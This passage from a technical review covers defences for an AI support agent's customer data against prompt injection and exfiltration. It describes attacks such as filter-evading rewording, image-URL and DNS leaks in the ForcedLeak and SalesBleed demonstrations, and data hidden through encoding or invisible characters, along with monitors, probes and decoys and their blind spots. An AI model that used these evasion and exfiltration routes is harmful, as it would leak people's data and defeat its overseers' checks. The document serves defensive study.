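By contrast, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the plausible stories that fraudsters use on people. It also reports that filters which classify incoming text do not usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Both accounts may be right, because Khodayari and colleagues counted attacks whether or not they work, while OpenAI is describing the ones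 that do. Crude overrides may be the most common attacks and still cause few of the losses. If so, the 37% is the more relevant figure for a retailer worried about its customer table, and it may be optimistic.

### Attackers who know the rules

The attacks in these public collections did not target prompt-shield specifically. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and tailors the attack to it. Anyone can study prompt-shield's code and default thresholds because they are public.

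Munirathinam tried this on a small scale. The synonym matcher caught 19 of 20 override attacks at first, but none after Munirathinam reworded them using the matcher's vocabulary as a guide. In a second experiment, the writing-style detector caught all 20 of a different set of attacks, but none after Munirathinam adapted them to that detector. The full set of prompt-shield's detectors still caught all 20 adapted attacks, and 14 of them with the trained classifier switched off.

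The 20 out of 20 result does not show that the full set would catch the reworded attacks that had defeated the synonym matcher, because Munirathinam did not report running it on them. The attacks in the second experiment avoided one detector but were still overrides, so other rules had familiar words to match. An attacker who adapted to every detector at once would be a harder test, which Munirathinam has left for a later version. The experiments support the narrower claim that an attack shaped to avoid one kind of check may still trigger another that works differently.

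In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks could defeat all twelve of the published defences they examined.

The retailer can at least keep its own rules private. It can also watch for people who try different texts to find one that passes. prompt-shield has an optional feature that counts near misses from each source. In Munirathinam's test, ten texts from one source each scored 0.65, just under the blocking threshold of 0.70. The feature then lowered the threshold for that source to 0.60, so an eleventh text that scored 0.63 was blocked. A text with the same score from another source still passed. For stored records, the retailer would have to log who last edited each field, since the source would otherwise be its own database.

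David C recommends something similar for the agent's actions. Attackers will probably need to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal the attack early.

### Whether partial detection is worth having

Willison (2025) thinks filters of this kind are the wrong sort of security measure, even at much higher detection rates. In a note from June 2025, Willison rejects the argument that a mitigation that works 99% of the time is still worthwhile because no security fix is perfect. Willison replies that parameterised queries protect completely against SQL injection when programmers apply them correctly. If a programmer makes a mistake, somebody can report it, and the repair restores full protection. Willison argues that if this defence were only 99% effective, no database behind a website would be safe.

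A 1% failure rate would be tolerable for random accidents, but an attacker who can choose what to send will look for the 1% that gets through and use it every time. A missed phrase also differs from a programmer's mistake because attackers can still reword the command after the retailer adds the phrase to its list.

Defenders of rules do not usually dispute this, but argue that rules are cheap to run, fast and rarely wrong about known wording. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) write in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that pattern matching is highly precise on known attacks and adds almost no delay, but is brittle against new phrasing. In prompt-shield's own comparison, the library scanned 555 texts a second, while four trained detectors scanned 10 to 15. Khodayari and colleagues chose phrase matching for their web search because trained detectors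 would have cost too much to run on more than a billion pages.

Rules that rarely flag harmless text can still produce mostly false alerts when real attacks are scarce. In the web archive that made up the bulk of that search, phrase matching wrongly flagged fewer than one page in 100,000, yet more than half of the pages it flagged were harmless, many of them tutorials or articles about prompt injection. A support desk would see the same effect. If 10 attacks arrive among 10,000 genuine tickets, a rule set that detects 48% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.3% of genuine tickets will raise about 5 correct alerts and 30 false ones. Staff who find that six in seven alerts are false may stop reading them closely.

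Rules are best at catching the attacks that models are now best at resisting. OpenAI writes that models have become less vulnerable to plain injected commands as they have improved. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing instructions from their collection. Even smaller models reading plain text complied at most 8% of the time, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact. Blocking an override that the model would have ignored prevents no theft, so the share of thefts that rules prevent could be well below the share of attacks that they detect.

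The rules still have some use. A customer can open many tickets, so an attack that works once in a hundred attempts is worth blocking when doing so has almost no downside. Smaller and cheaper models, which a retailer might well choose for routine support, also complied most often.

Combining rules with other checks stops more attacks, but some still succeed. Ahmed and colleagues put pattern rules and a trained classifier in front of a customer-support chatbot, labelled each part of the prompt by its origin, and checked the answers before they went out. Averaged over three models, attack success fell from 71.4% to 11.3%, and the system flagged 4.8% of harmless queries. With only the best single layer, attack success was 27 percentage points higher than with the full system. The training and test attacks came from the same pool, so few of the test attacks were wholly unfamiliar.

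Much of the disagreement depends on what the retailer would do differently because it had a filter. If it let the agent read all 50,000 customer records because the filter had a good detection rate, Willison's objection would be decisive, since one reworded note could expose the whole table. If the agent can reach only the records of the customer it is talking to, regardless of any instructions in the text it reads, a missed attack exposes far less data and spending an afternoon on rules is reasonable. Even Munirathinam, who has spent much more time than that on detection, considers limits on what an agent's tools can do the strongest protection now available.

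## Blocking bulk export at the database query

An injected instruction that gets past the wording rules still has to make the agent fetch data before anyone can steal it. The fetch is easier to check than the instruction, because a query is in a formal language and its results can be counted. The same checks catch large reads that nobody intended, which can happen when a language model writes the SQL. In *SQL Query Engine*, Ijaz (2026) tested five models on 437 questions about real-world databases, and the best model fetched the right data for 49% of the questions.

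SQL Query Engine is an open-source program that turns plain-language questions into SQL and puts some limits on the queries. *AgentNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system from the bank JPMorganChase, and *AskDB* (Phan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a desktop assistant for analysts and database administrators. All three systems answer questions for people who are presumably entitled to the data. Strangers can write to a retailer's support agent, so a retailer that borrows these systems' limits for one has to work out what each limit protects.

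### The request and the text of the query

The earliest check is on the user's request, before the agent writes any SQL. A rule can look for phrases such as "all customers" or "export the list". It will flag an employee who openly asks for the whole table, but also a customer who wants to export their own order history or asks whether a sale is open to all customers. It misses any read caused by an injected instruction, as in the Supabase demonstration, because the user's own request is harmless.

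AskDB gives this job to a language model instead of a keyword list. The model classifies each request as low or high risk. High-risk requests are those that change data, read a table that may be large or sensitive, or ask for vague administrative work, such as cleaning up old logs. If a request would touch personal data, AskDB presents a plan and waits for approval. Phan and colleagues prefer a model because it can recognise personal data in less obvious columns, such as a user's biography.

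AskDB asks the person who made the request to approve it. That is a reasonable safeguard for an analyst who hadn't realised that a query would show personal data. In a support chat, though, that person is a customer, who can't give permission on behalf of the other 49,999 customers. The published tests don't show how well the approval step works even for analysts, because the simulated user gave a standard approval whenever AskDB asked for confirmation.

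Once the model has written a query, a regular expression can search it for the asterisk that requests every column, or for a missing WHERE clause (the part that restricts which rows the query returns). AskDB intercepts queries for every column of a large table, explains the effect on performance and asks which columns the user needs. Phan and colleagues present this as an efficiency measure. It does little for privacy, because requesting all twenty columns is normal when looking up one customer, and a query for only the email column can still cause a serious leak if it returns 50,000 customers.

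Matching the text is a weak check because many different queries return the same rows. A query that names all twenty columns fetches the same data as one that uses the asterisk. Bogdanov and colleagues list "multiple valid SQL queries for a single correct answer" as a known difficulty in their field, and all three papers score a generated query by the data it returns, regardless of its wording. A text rule can fail even without an attacker, since a model may phrase the same query differently the next day.

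Text rules also block harmless queries. AgentNLQ blocks nine kinds of statement that change a database, including insert, update, delete and replace. If the retailer searched for those words anywhere in a query, it would block queries that read a column called "last_update" or use SQL's replace function to tidy a phone number. A text rule is more useful for prompting the model to try again. The tool can return an error with an instruction to name the columns and the customer needed, which easily corrects a careless query.

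### The parsed query

A parser breaks a query into its grammatical parts and arranges them in a tree, so a rule can test what the query does without depending on how it is spelled. In the tree, "last_update" is the name of a column and cannot be confused with a command to update something. AgentNLQ already passes its queries through a parser called SQLGlot, but to find syntax errors. The retailer could use the same tree to accept a query only if it meets these conditions:

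- It is a single statement that reads data.
- Every table and column in it is on an allowlist.
- It returns rows only for the customer whose identity the retailer has verified in this conversation.

The first two conditions are fairly easy to test. The third is the most valuable and the hardest to test, because a query can contain the right customer number and still return other customers' records. The rule-writer can avoid most of this difficulty by accepting only a few simple forms of query.

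A parser has no access to the data, so it cannot determine how many rows a query will return. A search for orders sent to one postcode might find two in a village and several hundred at a university. The parser also cannot determine what data is in a view, which is a saved query that other queries can use like a table. Each view therefore needs its own entry on the allowlist, and somebody has to check what it contains before adding it.

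The strict version of these rules blocks some legitimate work. If a customer gives only an order number, the agent searches by order, and the rule on customers blocks the query. The rules also block staff from checking which of yesterday's parcels are late, because that requires rows from many customers. For order-number searches, a programmer can write the query in advance, let the model supply the order number, and have the software add the verified customer's number. The model then writes no SQL, so there is none to parse. Row-level security can enforce the same customer restriction inside the database.

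### Read-only connections and row caps

SQL Query Engine makes its database connection read-only as soon as the connection opens. The database then rejects any command to insert, change or delete data, whatever the model has written. This is more reliable than a list of forbidden statements like AgentNLQ's, because it doesn't depend on recognising them. AskDB can't use a read-only connection because administrators need it to make changes, so it requires two confirmations before it empties or removes a table.

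Like Supabase's read-only mode, all of these measures protect the data from change but not from disclosure, because a bulk export only reads data.

Counting the rows a query returns looks more promising, but a privacy control also has to consider whether 50 rows belong to one customer or to 50, and whether the next query fetches another 50. The row limits in SQL Query Engine serve purposes that depend on neither. By default, it returns at most 50 rows per query. Ijaz explains that this cap prevents runaway queries from exhausting the computer's memory. A separate limit saves tokens by letting the model see only three rows while it repairs a query.

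Two other features of the program show that the cap was hardly meant to protect privacy. On the first request in a session, the program fetches sample rows from every table and gives them to the model, which uses them to describe the database. If one of the tables holds customer records, some of those records enter the prompt before anyone has asked about a customer. The program also treats an empty result as a failure and has the model rewrite the query, because overly strict filters are a common mistake. That helps an analyst who chose the wrong dates. In a support chat, however, an empty result may be the correct answer for a customer with no orders, and a looser filter could return another customer's orders.

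High accuracy scores don't rule out excessive reads either. AgentNLQ reaches 78.1% on a standard test, but Bogdanov and colleagues count a result as correct even if it contains other values besides the right answer. A support agent might read out an extra column that an analyst could ignore.

A row cap is still worth having because it stops a single runaway query with almost no overhead. But if a business customer has 80 orders and the tool silently drops the last 30, the agent may tell the customer that those orders don't exist. The tool should return a notice when it cuts a list short, and the retailer should set a different cap for each tool. One row is enough for a customer lookup, while a list of one verified customer's orders could safely run to several hundred.

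### A budget of customers

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 200 conversations a day and makes two queries in each, so the retailer allows it 400 queries a day. With a cap of 50 rows per query, the most it can read is

400 queries × 50 rows = 20,000 rows a day.

If every row belonged to a different customer, someone who controlled the agent could read all 50,000 customers' records in two and a half days without exceeding either limit. A record budget of 200 customers a day would reduce the possible daily loss from 20,000 customers to 200, however the queries were arranged. Reading the whole table would then take 250 days.

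To apply the budget, the tool compares the customer numbers in each result with a list of the customers whose records the agent has already read that day. Customers on the list don't count against the budget again. If the new customers would bring the total above 200, the tool withholds the whole result and alerts staff. Otherwise, it adds them to the list. Every copy of the agent has to share the same list, because ten copies with separate lists could together read the records of 2,000 customers a day.

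Some results contain no customer numbers, so the tool can't count the customers in them. Such a result might be an average order value drawn from thousands of customers, which normally identifies none of them, or a list of email addresses, which may identify everyone on it. The tool should therefore reject results without customer numbers unless a programmer has approved the query in advance. The sample rows that a program like SQL Query Engine reads at the start of a session should also count towards the budget, or come from invented records.

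With a budget of exactly 200, the agent might reach the limit by lunchtime on a busy day in the week before Christmas, and every later customer would have to wait for a person. The retailer could base the budget on its busiest days instead, but a limit of 400 would double the possible loss on quiet days.

A second budget for each conversation interferes less with normal service, because a customer rarely needs the agent to open more than one account. With a street check like the one Zhao and colleagues tested, the lookup returns no account until the details match, so the limit could be as low as one or two accounts per conversation. An injected instruction that took over one conversation could then expose one or two customers, and the daily budget would limit the damage if it took over many.

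Both budgets count records the same way whether the agent is serving a customer or helping a thief. A thief who stays within the daily limit can keep taking records until someone notices, and losing the records of 200 carefully chosen customers may be worse than losing 2,000 random ones. The retailer also has to decide what the agent may read about each customer, because a name and a full payment history each count as one record.

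### A separate route for the monthly report

Once a month, the retailer's finance team needs a list of 5,000 refunds. At 50 rows per query, the agent would need 100 queries to fetch it. If each refund went to a different customer, the list would take 25 days under a budget of 200 customers a day. Raising the budget to 5,000 would let the agent fetch the list in one day, but would also let it read 5,000 customers' records on any other day of the month.

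The report should have its own route, which the support agent doesn't use. A programmer writes the query once, with only the columns finance needs, and a colleague reviews it. The query runs on a schedule under its own database login. A manager approves the report and any later change to it, and that manager should not be the person who asked for it, unlike in AskDB. The rows go straight to a folder the finance team can open. The export doesn't need a language model to read 5,000 refunds, so an instruction planted in one of them has no model to influence during the export.

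A simple threshold suits this route because the report is about the same size every month. A list of 5,200 rows is normal, but a list of 50,000 probably means someone has removed a filter. If finance only needs totals, the database can calculate them without returning any customer's row. The retailer can handle one-off exports the same way, with an approval that expires after a single run.

### Export rules on the platform

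Checks in the agent or its tools don't apply to someone who has stolen a login and queries the data directly. The platform that stores the data can log those reads too. Salesforce, whose cloud software holds customer records for many companies, lets administrators set rules that act on such events as they happen. According to Salesforce's *Get Started with Transaction Security*, each rule specifies an event type, a condition and an action. The action can block the operation, ask for further proof of identity, or do nothing while the administrator tests the rule.

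In the worked example in Salesforce's *Create Transaction Security Policies*, an administrator blocks any report export of 1,000 rows or more. The rule tests each export separately, so, like the 50-row cap, it doesn't limit the total. It also covers only reports. Programs usually fetch data through an API, an interface for other software, and API queries need a separate rule. According to Salesforce's *ApiEvent*, the log of these queries requires a paid add-on and omits some kinds of call. Salesforce logs downloads of results from its bulk interface separately, as described in *BulkApiResultEvent*.

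In 2026, Salesforce announced a default rule for customers who pay for its monitoring products. Anyone who exports more than 10,000 records through the user interface has to prove their identity again. *Salesforce Security Roadmap 2026* (Bassett, 2026) says enforcement would begin in live systems on 13 July. That limit would be a fifth of the retailer's customers, so the retailer would want to add a much lower threshold of its own.

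Such controls can easily disrupt ordinary work, as Salesforce found with a related check that asked users for fresh proof of identity when they used reports and dashboards. Salesforce tried it first on customers' test systems. Salesforce's *Balancing Security and Agility* reports that dashboards embedded in home pages showed an error instead of the prompt. When administrators logged in as another user to fix a problem, the prompt went to that user. Some customers paused their scheduled reports to avoid the check. Salesforce then limited it to exports and exempted automated background jobs, because nobody is present to answer a prompt. The exemption is sensible, but it leaves a check that guards against a hijacked employee session and offers little protection against a program.

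Salesforce also monitors data access by programs with a detector that learns each user's habits. An older version of the company's documentation gives the example of a user who normally downloads 10 accounts and one day downloads 1,000. According to Salesforce's *ApiAnomalyEvent*, the detector needs a short processing time. An alert can therefore cut short an export that lasts hours, but may come too late for one that takes a minute.

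### The Klue breach

In June 2026, an attacker took customer and sales data from many companies' Salesforce accounts without going through an AI agent. The attacker got in through Klue, whose market intelligence software connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), the attacker used a compromised token for GitHub, a service that stores program code, to insert code into Klue's integration service on 11 June. That code collected the credentials Klue used to connect to its customers' accounts. Huntress (2026), a security firm that was one of the victims, had earlier traced the breach to a credential left over from an abandoned prototype.

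The attacker then queried the customers' records directly. McCabe and Feminella (2026), in *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft*, describe automated queries over roughly 24 hours, including almost a thousand within 15 minutes in at least one company's account. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) that more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales notes. The stolen files also included near-empty records from a payment integration that Huntress had installed but never used, which it took as a sign that the attacker had exported everything within reach.

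Rules inside an agent would not have detected any of this, because no agent made the queries and there was no prompt to read. Making the connection read-only would not have prevented the theft either, since the attacker only needed to read. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per API request, but Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) reports that the attacker fetched large results a page at a time. A thousand full pages would hold two million records. McCabe and Feminella did not have a count of the records taken when they wrote. The 10,000-record rule was not yet in force, and it would not have covered an export through the API.

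The theft left traces in Salesforce's logs, where Datadog found surges of read queries across many record types and surges of failed queries. Some queries failed because the table was too large, and others because the account lacked permission to read it. An established integration should rarely make such requests, so failures are a useful signal even when query volume alone is not. FINRA advises firms to look for automated or high-volume queries over short periods.

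This helps only if somebody is watching the logs. McCabe and Feminella say that companies usually monitor integrations much less closely than employees' accounts. Microsoft (2026) places Klue in a series with two similar campaigns from 2025. It found that the thefts often looked like the integrations' normal activity and caused no unusual sign-ins. Salesforce told Klue about the activity on 12 June, and Huntress later searched its query logs to establish what it had lost. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Salesforce also disabled the connection to Klue's application, which cut off its legitimate users too.

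The retailer's support agent should be easier to monitor than an integration that copies data in bulk, because it reads only about 200 customers' records on a normal day. If the retailer kept its records in Salesforce, it could compare the rows Salesforce logs under the agent's login with the rows the agent's tools receive. If Salesforce had logged 5,000 rows but the tools had received only 900, somebody else would probably be using the login.

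The comparison would raise a false alarm if the program simply added up the row counts in the log. According to an older version of the Salesforce documentation, when a large result arrives in batches, the first event records the total and each later event records a batch. A result of 5,000 rows in batches of 2,000 would therefore add up to at least 8,000. Once the program counts rows correctly, the retailer can have it disable the login automatically when the mismatch is large, because waiting even 15 minutes for a person could allow another thousand queries. While the login was disabled, customers would have to deal with human staff until someone had checked the alert and issued a new login.

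## Checking where data goes and what it contains

Even with a record budget, the retailer's agent may read 200 customers' records on an ordinary day, and an injected instruction could make it send some of those records to a thief. The last chance to prevent this is just before the data leaves. A destination check compares the receiving address with an allowlist, and a content check searches the message for data that should not be in it.

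### Where the agent may send data

For email, the allowlist can be a single address. The agent should send email only to the address stored for the customer whose identity the retailer has verified in that conversation. The email tool can look up this address, so the model never has to supply a recipient.

An agent that can also edit contact details should not be able to change an address and use it straight away. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, in August 2025 the company began requiring confirmation from a person before agents on its Agentforce platform could update a customer's contact details, reset a password or add a comment to a support case. A case comment can carry data out in the same way as the ticket message in the Supabase demonstration. Confirmation protects an honest customer, who will probably refuse a password reset they did not request, but it doesn't help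 when the person in the chat is the thief.

Web addresses need more care, because a reply can send data out without anyone clicking anything. When a chat window displays an image, the reader's browser requests it from the web address in the reply. That address can include text after the site's name, which the site's server normally records. If an injected instruction makes the agent write customer data into an image address, the data is sent as soon as the reply appears. A link can send data in the same way, but usually only after someone clicks it. Zenity, a security company, traces the use of images for this purpose to a June 2023 demonstration against Microsoft's Bing assistant.

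The retailer can block this route in two places. The software that displays replies can delete every image, and every link to a site that is not on the allowlist. The web page around the chat window can give the browser a content security policy, which lists the sites the browser may load images from. If the software misses an image, the browser will not fetch it from a site outside that list.

The list of sites can be short, perhaps the retailer's own shop and its couriers' tracking pages. The software has to compare the whole site name, because searching for the shop's name anywhere in the address would accept many other sites. A still safer design is one where the model writes no web addresses. It writes a placeholder for the tracking link, and ordinary code inserts the right address for that order.

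### Two demonstrations against Salesforce's allowlists

Within a year, researchers reported two ways of getting customer data past Salesforce's lists of permitted sites. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, reported the first, ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025. The attack entered through Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that copies enquiries from a company's public web form into its customer records, where an Agentforce agent could later read them.

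The data left in an image request. Salesforce's content security policy was meant to prevent such requests, but it still permitted a domain whose registration had expired (Willison, 2025). According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, anyone could buy that domain for $5. The researchers registered it and showed that records from the form reached their server. Noma pointed out in a statement published by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that an expired domain "retains its trusted status while being under malicious control".

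Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that ForcedLeak had a severity score of 9.4, but it was a demonstration. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes a method that attackers could have used, although its headline suggests that a theft took place.

Salesforce took back the domain and corrected the policy. By 8 September it was also enforcing Trusted URLs, an allowlist for the links that its agents generate or open. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Salesforce calling this a "crucial defense-in-depth control" for cases where an injection has already succeeded. Salesforce's customers were also advised to search their existing enquiries for unusual instructions, since the correction did not remove text that someone might already have planted.

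Zenity reported the second demonstration, SalesBleed, in June 2026. Poireault writes that the attack again came through a Web-to-Lead form, and that the attacker needed neither a Salesforce login nor a click from an employee. This time the data got past Trusted URLs by leaving through the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to find the server behind a site's name. A DNS lookup can carry data even if the computer never loads a page. In their text, the researchers asked for company names and deal sizes, but the agent's query tool could also have reached contacts and other records. On 18 August, Salesforce finished fixing the way it removes untrusted links.

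ForcedLeak is a reason to review an allowlist regularly. The retailer should make someone responsible for each site on its list, check automatically that the expected company still owns it, and delete sites that replies no longer link to. Otherwise, if a courier goes out of business, anyone could buy its web address while it is still on the list.

SalesBleed is harder to plan for, because a rule that blocks page requests does not necessarily block the name lookup that comes before them. On its own servers, the retailer can make the agent use a lookup service that answers only for permitted names. It can't do that for the reader's browser, so the software has to delete any forbidden address before the reply reaches it. Fixing the link removal was presumably enough because the browser then never received the name to look up.

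Even a perfect allowlist of destinations would let data reach the wrong person, because the customer's chat window is always permitted. If the agent shows one customer another customer's address there, only a content check can catch it.

### Data with a recognisable format

A regular expression can find nearly every email address in a reply, because each has an @ sign between a name and a domain. A reply may properly include the customer's own address or the shop's, so the rule should ignore those two and flag any other.

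Payment card numbers are harder to recognise. Most have 16 digits, as do many other numbers, so content checks usually add a checksum test. Starting from the right, the test doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. Card issuers choose the last digit so that the total is a multiple of 10. The test is good at catching typing errors but much weaker at distinguishing card numbers from other numbers of the same length.

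Suppose the retailer's order numbers are 16 random digits. Whatever the first 15 are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits brings the total to a multiple of 10. A tenth of all order numbers therefore pass the test, and 10,000 of them would cause about

10,000 × 1/10 = 1,000 false alarms.

Almost every reply about a delivery mentions an order number, so the rule would hold up roughly one such reply in ten. The retailer could also test the first few digits, because card numbers begin with only certain combinations. But order numbers usually run in sequence and begin with the same digits, so this test would remove either nearly all of the false alarms or none. It would be simpler to put a letter in the middle of every new order number, or to have the check skip any number that belongs to an order the agent has just looked up.

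A retailer that uses an outside company to process payments may store no full card numbers. The card rule would then mostly catch numbers that customers had typed into tickets.

Much of what a thief would want has no distinctive format. The SalesBleed demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes. A company name can be almost any words, and a deal size is just a number. The retailer's table has similar fields, the customer's name and the order value. A rule that flagged pairs of capitalised words would catch a customer called Rose Field but also every mention of Royal Mail, and one that flagged sums of money would hold every reply that gave a refund amount.

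### Comparing replies with known records

The retailer can find names and order values by comparing the reply with its own records. The lookup tool already tracks whose records it has returned in a conversation. Before a reply goes out, the software can search it for any value from those records that doesn't belong to the verified customer. If the agent has opened only one or two accounts, the search is short and a single match justifies holding the reply. In the same-name conversations that Zhao and colleagues staged, the other customer's street was in the tool output, so this check could have stopped the agents from reading it out.

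Data can also reach the prompt by a route the tool did not record, such as a ticket in which one customer mentions another. To catch that, the software would have to compare each reply with all 50,000 records, and many matches would be accidental. A sofa price may appear in thousands of orders, and hundreds of customers may live on streets with the same name. The software could hold a reply only when it contains at least two values from the same person's record, such as a surname and a street.

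An exact comparison fails when the same data is written slightly differently. The table may have "12 High St." where the agent writes "12 High Street", so the software should first standardise abbreviations, spaces and capitals on both sides. It will still miss an agent that describes an order of £498 as "about five hundred pounds". Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) reports that an exact-match check lowered exfiltration by an adaptive attacker only from 56.7% to 50.0%. The comparison is therefore much more useful for catching an agent's mistakes than for stopping a determined attacker.

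### Decoy records

A decoy is an invented record that nobody has a legitimate reason to read. If one appears in a query result or an outgoing message, something has probably gone wrong. The check only has to match records that the retailer wrote itself.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested decoys for passwords and access keys. They placed false credentials in the text that the model reads and kept the real ones in a separate store for the tools. For a simpler case, in which the prompt contains both kinds and a thief takes one at random, they give the chance of detection as

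k / (m + k) × (1 − β),

where k is the number of decoys, m is the number of real credentials, and β is the chance that the check misses a decoy in the output. In their tests the check noticed 99% of single decoys. With one real key and three decoys, it would therefore catch the thief about 74% of the time. The formula fails if anything in the prompt indicates which key is real, because the thief will then avoid the decoys.

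A detector that looked only for decoys caught 30% of a mixture of single-message attacks, with no false alarms. This detection rate is low, but few other content checks are so rarely wrong when they flag something.

Decoys work better in a customer table, because a thief normally wants many records. If the retailer adds 50 invented customers to its 50,000 real ones, a thief who copies 200 records at random has an 18% chance of including at least one decoy. For 2,000 records the chance is 87%, and a copy of the whole table includes all 50. With about 175 decoys, the retailer would have an even chance of catching a theft of 200 records. A thief who picks out particular people may not copy any decoys.

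The decoys have to look like ordinary customers, without a field that marks them as false. The retailer should keep the list of decoys outside the customer database and have the lookup tool compare every result with it, so that the alarm goes off before the data reaches the model. Routine jobs that read many customer records, such as the shop's newsletter and the monthly report, will also set off the alarm unless the programmers leave the decoys out of those queries. If each decoy has an email address whose inbox only the retailer can read, a message to one of them may also reveal a theft that every other check missed.

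### Checking tool calls as well as replies

Many content checks examine only the text that the user sees. In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay measured how much such a check would miss. They built a test agent that could make web requests and had sensitive data in its prompt. In 480 runs, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained an injected instruction, and the agent leaked data in 423 of them. In 95.0% of the successful attacks, the data left only through network requests, while the visible reply looked harmless. In 120 runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted the attackers' server.

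The agent ran on a small open-weight model with few safeguards, so the 88% success rate is weak evidence about current commercial agents. The 95% figure matters more to the retailer, because a content check on replies cannot detect a web request, whichever model the agent uses.

Lan and colleagues also compared defences, testing each in 30 runs. A warning in the operator's instructions reduced the share of runs in which data left from 100% to 66.7%. Marking the web page as untrusted made no difference by itself, but combining it with the warning reduced the share to 56.7%. With an allowlist of four sites, the model still tried to send the data in all 30 runs, but the list blocked every attempt because it did not include the attackers' site.

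The experiment is weaker evidence for the keyword filter than for the allowlist, because the filter's result is harder to interpret. The filter blocked requests containing words such as "password" and "token", and no data got out. But the model attempted a request in only 23.3% of those runs, compared with 100% with no defence, and a filter that inspects finished requests should not change how often the model makes them. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reworded or encoded the data. That would explain why the filter missed requests, but not why no data got out.

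They also list several limits of allowlists. An attacker may take over a permitted site. A permitted site may also forward requests to another site, so the software has to check the destination again after each redirection. They did not test sending data out through DNS, the route that SalesBleed used. They found that spreading data over several requests left less of it in each one but made the attack fail more often. The retailer should therefore add up what the agent sends to each destination over a whole conversation.

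For the retailer, every tool call that can carry text to an outsider needs a check before the software runs it:

| Exit | Where the data may go | What the content check looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | The current customer's chat window | Other customers' details, decoys, secret keys, any link the software did not insert |
| Email | The verified customer's stored address | The same, in the subject, body and attachments |
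| Note on a ticket | A ticket that belongs to the verified customer | The same |
| Web request | The courier's tracking service | Anything except a valid tracking number |

Web requests can have the strictest rule because they have only one purpose. The check rejects everything except the tracking number of the customer's own order, so it doesn't have to recognise personal data. A rule this strict wouldn't work for chat replies, because the agent has to be able to answer in ordinary sentences.

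### Monitors for disguised and gradual leaks

Researchers have proposed several monitors for data that a text search would miss, because it leaves in disguise or a little at a time.

Besides decoys, Chauhan and Revankar's system keeps a running leakage score. A small model estimates how much each reply reveals about a secret. The system adds up these estimates and blocks further replies when the total reaches a limit. In 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each, most with about six attempts to extract part of a credential, the score detected 90% of the leaks. A language model that judged each reply separately detected 12%, and a search for the secret itself detected none.

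The leaks that the score missed came early in conversations that ended before the total reached the limit. A single reply can add only about 4 points towards a limit of 10, so the score cannot catch a leak completed in one message. The total also resets to zero in each new conversation. The retailer could fix that by storing the total with the customer's account, unless the attacker has many accounts.

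The same system has a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes while processing text and looks for signs that the model is about to use a credential. The whole system detected 94% of single-message attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. Without the probe, it detected 71%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. No part of the system covers the values that an agent passes to its tools, a gap that Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. Lan and colleagues' agent leaked its data in those values.

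*MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity to detect when the model is encoding data to disguise it. The monitor reads this activity once just before the model starts to write and again as it writes. The first reading helps show whether the model will encode the data itself or have a tool do it, so the monitor also covers some tool calls. At fixed thresholds, it flagged 69 of 81 attacks.

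Over all 126 scenarios, 45 of them harmless, the monitor reached an AUC of 0.918. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Revankar and colleagues contrast this with 0.518 for checking only the output, but that check measured only how predictable the text was. Simple output checks can evidently do much better, since on another of their test sets the share of digits in the text gave an AUC of 0.874, against 0.969 for the monitor.

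The monitor's false-alarm rate depended heavily on the model. On harmless tasks that involve encoding, such as explaining how a code works, it was 0% with Qwen-7B, 18.8% with Mistral-7B and 100% with Phi-3.5. Few customers of a furniture shop ask for such explanations, and the monitor raised no false alarms on 1,489 ordinary responses. A larger obstacle is that both this monitor and the probe need access to the model's internal activity, which a retailer that rents a commercial model over the internet does not normally have.

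*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that works with any model because it handles only what the agent sends. It is meant for messages that go to a permitted destination and contain no recognisable secret, but have data hidden in details such as invisible characters, spacing or the choice between synonyms. The monitor rewrites messages to destroy any hidden data, rather than trying to prove that they contain some. It also limits how much suspicious content can go to each destination, and can delay or block messages once that limit is reached.

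Metere measured how much hidden data a receiver could still recover. The monitor reduced this amount by an average of 60.2% in its default mode, which uses only the least disruptive rewriting, and by 100% with every stage active. The default mode left four of the hiding methods untouched, though it flagged them in every trial. Metere built both the monitor and the test attacks, so the 100% figure covers only methods that the designer had in mind. The monitor would also need a separate content check to find another customer's address written in plain view.

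Full rewriting is risky for customer support because it can change the wording of a refund offer or the layout of a list of orders. Deleting invisible characters takes little computation and closes some of these channels without changing most replies. Persian and several Indian languages use some of these characters in ordinary spelling, although Metere considers them to have no legitimate use in an agent's messages. A retailer whose customers write in those languages should permit the characters needed to spell them.

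## Adding trained detectors and model judges

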